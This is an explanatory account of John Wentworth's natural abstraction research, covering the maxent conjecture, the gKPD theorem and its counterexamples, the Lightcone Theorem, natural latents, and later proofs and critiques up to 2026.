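The local terms come from the graph, because the distribution is a product with one factor for each variable and its parents, and the proof of gKPD compresses the logarithms of these factors one by one. A chain of layers could preserve parity as a single non-local feature, but parity does not cause this problem under resampling. When 100 particles are independent, their parity is lost once every particle has been redrawn. But suppose a row of extra variables records the running parity of the particles. The values on either side of a particle then determine its state, so resampling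 changes nothing and all 100 bits are conserved. In that case there is no low-dimensional summary, and gKPD does not apply.

### Exact constraints and exponential ones

A reader of *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* noticed that Wentworth had left out the condition that the set of possible data must not change with the parameter. For observations spread uniformly between 0 and θ, the largest observation is a sufficient statistic at every sample size, but the distribution is not an exponential family. Wentworth's proof fails in such cases because the log-odds become infinite when data are possible under one value of θ and impossible under another. Wentworth accepted the correction. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that Jeffreys, an early Bayesian statistician, omitted the same condition when he stated the theorem.

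The combined argument violates this condition whenever resampling conserves anything exactly. The factor I[F(X) = F(X⁰)] gives zero probability to every state where F(X) differs from F(X⁰), so the set of possible states depends on X⁰. But an exponential factor with finite multipliers doesn't exclude any state that was possible under P[X]. The two formulas for P[X|X⁰] can therefore agree only if F has the same value in every possible state, in which case there is no abstraction to describe.

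The formula can still be true with exceptions, but its exponential part may be empty. In the example of the coin and its perfect record, X⁰ fixes the coin, and the record copies the coin regardless of X⁰. The coin is therefore an exception variable, and the record needs no multiplier. This leaves the exponential part empty and the whole abstraction in the exception, so dropping the exceptions for convenience would discard what the formula was meant to describe.

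An infinite multiplier can fix a feature only at its maximum or minimum. For 100 coins, an infinite multiplier on the number of heads can force all heads or all tails, but it cannot force exactly 30 heads. Forcing 30 heads would take a feature such as (number of heads − 30)², which contains a product for every pair of coins and so is not a sum of local terms on a sparse graph.

The difficulty remains despite Lang's formal proof of gKPD. *Natural Abstractions* extends the theorem to undirected graphs but leaves some regularity conditions to be clarified, and its statement of the theorem does not discuss cases where the set of possible states changes. If the final conditions exclude these cases, the theorem will not cover exact conservation, and if they allow them, the uniform distribution is a counterexample.

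The exponential form could still be a good approximation. As with the 100 particles, a maxent distribution is almost exactly right about any two of 100 coins when exactly 30 show heads. Over all 100 coins it is further off: its entropy is 88.1 bits, and the true entropy is 84.6. The gap of 3.5 bits is only 0.035 bits per coin, and the gap per coin shrinks as the number of coins grows. (Resampling one coin at a time would not shuffle these coins, because the other 99 determine each one.)

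*Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus* (2017) distinguishes the two kinds of constraint. Conditioning on the average of a large sample makes the probabilities for the next observation approximately maxent. Assuming instead that the average is a sufficient statistic gives exactly an exponential family, by KPD, but does not determine the reference distribution or the prior over the multipliers. Wentworth's argument goes from an exact constraint to an exponential distribution without the large-sample step that would connect them. He expected small violations of gKPD's assumptions to cause only small errors in its conclusion, but this needs a separate proof here, because the log-odds change infinitely when an event goes from possible to impossible.

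### Two definitions of abstraction

Wentworth thought that resampling and gKPD basically gave the result he wanted, at least for abstractions defined by resampling. He found the exception terms annoying, and hoped that the more fundamental derivation he suspected existed would avoid the awkward detour through gKPD.

Wentworth's main worry was that resampling might give different abstractions than the Telephone Theorem does. He argued that the two agree when information is perfectly conserved over an infinite distance. Information that survives through infinitely many separate layers must be present in each of them, so when resampling changes a variable in one layer, the other layers still contain the information. Resampling also improves on the Telephone Theorem in this limit, because a single summary works for every way of dividing the system into layers.

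Once some loss is allowed, information can survive many redraws without being available far away. For example, in a long row of two-state particles where each has a 1 percent chance of differing from its left-hand neighbour, the correlation between two particles 500 places apart is about 0.00004, so almost no information travels that far. But a redraw depends on the neighbours on both sides, and when these agree, the new value differs from them only about once in 10,000 times. If every particle starts out excited, about 95 percent are still excited after an average of 500 redraws each, so the row still carries a great deal of information about its starting state.

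Wentworth thought that knowing what fades with distance simplifies planning and inference, and that knowing what resampling conserves makes it easier to sample from large models. In May 2022, he had no efficient way to compute both kinds of information in a large system and compare them. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* later offered an error bound for a single redraw in the approximate case, but two readers found a counterexample.

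## From maximum entropy to natural latents, 2022 to 2026

Two reviews of Wentworth's research appeared in March 2023. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner reported that Wentworth had lost confidence in both the maxent conjecture and his proof of it, and now put the chance that the whole statement was wrong at 80 percent. Both reviews also objected that some of his results, including the Telephone Theorem, held only in infinite limits. His next theorems were attempts to avoid those limits.

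### The reviews of March 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner thought that most interesting abstractions involve information that matters nearby but is lost at great distances. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise has erased all trace of it in another galaxy, so a theorem about infinitely distant information would treat it as an irrelevant detail. Wentworth agreed, and replied that finite approximation had been a major focus of his for a couple of months. He had kept his proofs informal partly because he did not yet know the right way to handle approximation and saw little point in making the wrong version rigorous. He also admitted that the finite case was proving harder than he had expected.

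The reviewers found that Wentworth had not proved several central claims, including that different minds learn the same abstractions and that abstractions form a discrete set instead of blending into one another. His results also did not account for how a mind stores information. For example, a scrambled message that nobody can feasibly unscramble contains all the information in the original, but is useless to a reader. Wentworth largely accepted these points.

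Wentworth disputed another objection, that his definitions depend on how one divides a system into variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of either one reveals which side the other is on. Describing the same pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles can remove this redundancy. Wentworth answered that physics supplies a preferred division, because interactions are local and no agent's senses would combine five distant patches of space into one variable. One reviewer replied that physicists use centres of mass all the time.

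The reviewers also worried about the lack of major experiments. Wentworth regarded the natural abstraction hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and three times in 2021 he had seemed optimistic about testing it soon. He replied that he had run some simple checks the previous summer on networks that recognize handwritten digits. He said he ran experiments to find the right answers quickly and was not yet trying to convince others.

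Soares shared Wentworth's goals and liked his intuitions, but found the technical ideas oversold. When he offered a counterexample to one theorem, Wentworth explained that the theorem requires a certain sequence never to repeat, and therefore needs infinitely many variables. Soares objected that the world contains only finitely many windows, so the theorem could not explain the concept of a window. Wentworth replied that they had held their discussions when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak.

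### The Lightcone Theorem

In May 2023, Wentworth published the Lightcone Theorem, a result for finite systems. It concerns the resampling process from his second maxent argument, run for a fixed number of steps, T. Each step redraws a set of non-neighbouring variables given the current values of their neighbours. The theorem states that, given the starting state X⁰, any groups of variables at least 2T apart in the graph are exactly independent in the final state.

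This holds because influence spreads by at most one place per step. In a row of particles, the random draws that can affect particle 50 within ten steps all happen fewer than ten places away from it. The same is true of particle 70, so no draw can affect both, and the starting state is all they have in common. (In physics, the lightcone of an event contains everything that a signal from it could reach.)

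Wentworth was surprised that the independence was exact. A commenter thought it was obvious and objected that the theorem lets an observer ignore only information that could never have mattered. A useful abstraction also leaves out information that could have mattered but that noise nearly always erases. Wentworth answered that resampling itself erases such information, so the next step was to keep only the part of X⁰ that still affects the final state. Keeping all of X⁰ would not be an abstraction, since X⁰ is as large as the system.

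Wentworth still hoped to derive a maxent form from this. His idea was to choose large regions separated by gaps of at least 2T, treat them as independent, and apply the gKPD theorem. With T = 10, regions of 1,000 particles separated by gaps of 20 would cover 98 percent of a long row. But a formula for the whole system would have to neglect the gaps, and all direct interaction between the regions runs through them. Wentworth called this kind of approximation extremely sketchy. Even if it worked, he expected a less elegant result than the one he had hoped for a year earlier, which he no longer thought was right.

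### Natural latents

By the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell had a definition of abstraction that did not need infinite limits. A latent variable is one that an observer adds to a model to explain the data, such as the unknown bias of a die. Let X₁, …, X_n be the parts of a system. In the strict form that they later adopted, a natural latent Λ satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given Λ, the parts are independent of one another.
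- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to determine Λ.

For two distant chunks of gas at equilibrium, the temperature and pressure together very nearly satisfy both conditions. An observer can measure them in either chunk, and given their values, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in the other. If Λ also included the result of an unrelated die roll, it would still mediate, but neither chunk would determine it. If Λ recorded only whether the gas was hotter than 50°C, either chunk would determine it, but it would not mediate, because the chunks would still share information about the exact temperature.

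The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ is a mediator, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and Λ′ is redundant, meaning that it is a function of each part, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given Λ. Since they are always equal, Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if Λ′ is constant for each value of Λ.

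A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Every other mediator must therefore contain all its information, and the natural latent must contain the information in every other redundant variable, so two natural latents over the same parts determine each other. But many systems have no natural latent. For example, with two flips of a biased coin, neither flip is enough to determine the bias even roughly.

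The theorem also has a version for conditions that hold only approximately. For two parts,

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when Λ is known. On the right, the mutual information measures how far Λ falls short of mediating, and the two entropies measure how far each part falls short of determining Λ′. The argument for the bound treats Λ as known throughout. The uncertainty about Λ′ is then the information X₁ provides about it plus the uncertainty that remains once X₁ is also known, which is at most H(Λ′|X₁). The information X₁ provides about Λ′ cannot exceed what it provides about X₂ and Λ′ together, which is at most I(X₁; X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂).

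Wentworth and Lorell prove their results by manipulating diagrams of Bayes nets, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the theorem in terms of mutual information. When there are more than two parts, the diagrammatic bound grows with their number, so grouping them into a few large chunks usually helps.

In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second determines the first batch's median to within 0.058 bits. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half,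 since the two medians almost always agree for other coins.

The paper counts the larger redundancy error twice, and concludes that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately, as in the formula above, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.041. (The median itself is not a natural latent, because a batch with 900 heads predicts more heads in the next one than a batch with 510 does.)

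### Translation between two agents

The paper applies the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent must mediate between X₁ and X₂. The paper proves that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. Conversely, suppose that any mediator Bob might use determines Alice's latent. Bob could use X₁ itself, because once X₁ is known, X₂ can reveal nothing more about it. He could also use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

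This result answers the question of shared concepts more precisely than anything in Wentworth's earlier work, and it holds approximately in finite systems. It assumes the agents agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, so the reviewers' objection about the choice of variables still applies. It also guarantees that a translation exists, but Bob might need an impossible amount of computation to carry it out.

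The redundancy condition is strict enough to exclude some of the most obvious examples, such as a coin's bias. After 1,000 flips, an observer knows the bias to within a percentage point or two, but no finite number of flips determines it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell had originally used a weaker, "stochastic" condition, under which the second part should add almost nothing about Λ once an observer has seen the first, and vice versa. The coin's bias satisfies this only loosely, since a first batch of 1,000 flips provides roughly 4.4 bits of information about the bias and a second batch adds half a bit more.

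The weaker condition also allows latents to contain irrelevant noise. One stochastic natural latent for a series of coin flips might be the bias, and another might be the bias plus the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. An agent who used the first could not work out the second. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell therefore guaranteed only that one agent could faithfully express its latents in terms of the other's. They preferred the strict, "deterministic" condition, but worried that it would apply to too few real systems.

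They could have both advantages if every stochastic natural latent had a deterministic counterpart that was nearly as good. In one simple case, which a commenter described under *$500 Bounty Problem*, the first bit of a latent is meaningful and the later bits are mostly random, so one can keep only the first. Wentworth and Lorell offered the bounty in April 2025 for a general proof, and four months later announced their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen spent about 20 hours studying that proof, hoping to improve its bound, and found a fatal flaw, which they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. The theorem about Alice and Bob still held, because it assumes the deterministic condition, but nobody knew how widely it applied.

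In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof that he had developed with the help of language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For any latent Λ over two parts with finitely many values, there is a deterministic function Γ of the parts such that

I(X₁; X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂|Λ) + I(Λ; X₂|X₁) + I(Λ; X₁|X₂)].

The left side is the sum of the deterministic latent's errors, and the bracket is the sum of the stochastic latent's errors. In Lorell's proof C is 1,771, though his numerical tests suggested that the best possible value is close to 2. Other contributors soon lowered C to 698 and then to 96, and one extended the result to any number of parts.

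These constants are still too large to be useful unless the stochastic errors are tiny. For Carol's two batches, the bracket is about 1 bit, so the theorem allows an error of about 96 bits. A latent that never varied would have a total error of only about 3.9 bits. Lorell considered the proof too ugly to write out in prose and was looking for a simpler one that would give a smaller constant.

### Do concepts depend on the observer?

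The theorem about Alice and Bob shows when one agent can translate another's concept, but not whether both agents will care about the same parts of the world. Soares expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow a huge number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which ones it used. A commenter on the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth's yearly account of his research, similarly objected that love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for people because of how human minds work, and less natural for an AI built differently.

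The similarity of existing AI systems is weak evidence against this objection. They all learn from photographs, text and code that people made, so they may be similar because of their training data.

Wentworth replies by starting with the physical system. Collisions in a gas leave only a few conserved quantities to predict from, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to rely on them, however different their minds. This argument is convincing for a gas, but nobody has identified a comparable set of conserved quantities for humour, and for love, the relevant physical system includes the human minds whose influence is in dispute.

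Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect minds to use natural latents where they exist. A mind with limited capacity should favour the smallest variable that mediates between the things it wants to predict, and a mind that cannot rely on any single input should favour information it can recover from many inputs. They present these as intuitive expectations and have not proved them.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation also aims to explain when different agents will use the same latent variables. Shannon's information theory covers how to encode data when all of it must be encoded. *Condensation and Relevance* explains that condensation uses a "contribution relation", which works like a library's card catalogue, to show which stored items to retrieve for a particular situation. In one of Eisenstat's examples, several dice have unknown biases, and each observation provides information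 about some of the dice. The latents are the biases, and the relation records which dice matter for which observation.

Condensation allows concepts that only some parts of a system share. Suppose one box contains records of many rolls of a red die, a second contains rolls of a red and a blue die, and a third contains rolls of the blue die only. Neither die's bias is redundant across all three boxes, so natural latents require looking at the boxes in pairs, whereas condensation represents the whole pattern at once. *Condensation*, an introduction to Eisenstat's work, notes that its goals and methods closely resemble those of natural latents. In March 2026, *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* set out to compare their mathematics, which it said nobody had yet done. Concepts in condensation also depend on assumptions. Condensation provides assumptions and measures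 for choosing among models, and predicts which latents two agents will share if both satisfy them.

### What became of the maxent conjecture

Natural latents replaced Wentworth's earlier definitions of abstraction, but they do not settle how the details of a system are distributed once the abstraction is known, which was the subject of the maxent conjecture. Mediation means that P[X|Λ] is a product with one factor for each part, but the factors can have any form. Suppose two people each take 1,000 measurements of the same length. Given the length, their measurements are independent, and the second set adds about half a bit of information about the length to what the first provides. This holds whether the errors follow a normal or a Cauchy distribution, so the length is about equally close to being a natural latent in both cases, but only the normal errors give an exponential family.

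In late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell proposed a new maxent conjecture for natural latents. They first redrew every part of X at the same time, each given the original values of all the others, to produce a copy X′. They conjectured that whenever X has a natural latent, X′ is also a natural latent. In that case, the parts of X are independent given X′, and the parts of X′ are independent given X. By the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, the joint distribution of X and X′ would then be the exponential of a sum in which each term involves one part of X and one part of X′.

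The theorem requires every combination of values to be possible, which is an obstacle here as it was in the 2022 argument from resampling. An exact natural latent requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), which rules out every combination where the two differ. If nothing were ruled out, both functions would have to be constant, and the parts would be independent. Approximate natural latents have the same problem with probabilities very close to zero. Wentworth and Lorell noted that maxent distributions still seemed to go together with natural latents in physics, and asked whether some version of the argument could work.

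They also showed that an exact total, the kind of summary the 2022 argument used, can fail to be a natural latent. For a thousand rolls of a die, the bias is approximately natural in the weaker sense, because leaving out one roll hardly changes the estimate. The exact frequency of each number is not natural in that sense, because anyone who knows the frequencies and 999 of the rolls can work out the last one, so the rolls are not independent given the frequencies.

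The 2025 paper makes no claim about maximum entropy or exponential families. In that year's edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth still describes the gas with a Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which is the maximum-entropy distribution for a known average energy, but he does not mention the general conjecture. There appears to be no later proof or disproof of the conjecture, and no announcement that he has given it up.

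By then Wentworth's main focus had moved on from natural latents. He lists problems they leave open, including how to represent an abstraction, how to find the laws that relate abstractions to each other, and how to sample the details of a system given its high-level summary. Sampling a small neighbourhood requires realistic values for the variables on its boundary, and he does not know how to get them. The maxent conjecture would have given a formula for the distribution of the system's details, though not necessarily a fast way to sample from it.
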